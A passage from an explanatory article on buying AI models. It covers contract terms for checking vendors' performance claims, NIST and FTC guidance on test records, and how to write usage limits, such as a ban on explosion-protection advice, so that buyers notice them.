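- the evidence behind every performance figure that the vendor advertises, including tests with worse results
- written notice at least 30 days before a change of model, with new test results
- the right to test the system on the buyer's own cases, before signing and at any time afterwards, and to show the results to auditors, insurers and authorities
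- the right to cancel without a penalty if the vendor cannot support a performance claim

With item-level results, the plant can recalculate the score for its own mix of purchases, as in the 79% example, and check whether the errors have something in common. According to Princeton University, NIST's draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting item-level results alongside averages, and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

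A vendor may reasonably object that sharing its test questions would leak them into other models' training data. It can still let the buyer inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or provide the categories and marks without the questions.

To check advertised figures, the buyer can ask for the same kinds of records that the FTC requires Workado to keep. These include the test procedure and data, the steps taken to keep training and test data apart, and the reasons the test data suit the expected use. Having to give those reasons would have exposed Workado's problem immediately, because research abstracts are a poor sample of marketing text.

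The right to share results needs its own clause because some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests. A small buyer may not get all five terms. If so, it should probably give up the notice period rather than the right to test, because it can detect unannounced changes by testing regularly.

### Will anyone read the qualifications?

A purchasing manager might object that nobody reads reports like these. The vendor's original statement has seven words, and the rewritten one has more than a hundred. If readers skip the qualifications, the careful version may protect the company from legal liability more than it protects the people in the pump room.

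The objection is partly right. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that long or detailed documents can overwhelm readers. They suggest separate versions for different audiences, a clear structure that lets readers skip what they don't need, and formats that show details only on request. Separate versions take more work to maintain and can become inconsistent. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) also asks NIST to consider the non-technical people who use evaluation results.

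A company can decide what to put first by asking which facts would change what the reader does. A buyer who does not know that the assistant is banned for explosion protection may order the wrong motor, so the ban belongs at the top. Few buyers would act differently if they knew that the test had three runs per case, so that detail can go on the second page, where an auditor will find it. The first two sentences of the plant's memo cover what the assistant is for, who must check it and where it is banned.

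Many qualifications are too general to be useful. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so a buyer cannot use it to decide which answers to check. "Wrong on 8 of 20 explosion-protection requests" is about as short and much more useful, because it identifies a type of request where the answers need checking.

The most important limits should hold even if the buyer has not read the memo. For example, the plant can set its software to send every request for a motor in a hazardous area to an engineer. For the remaining limits, it can test the memo by giving it to five buyers and then asking each whether they may use the assistant to choose a motor for the pump room. If two answer yes, the plant should rewrite the memo.
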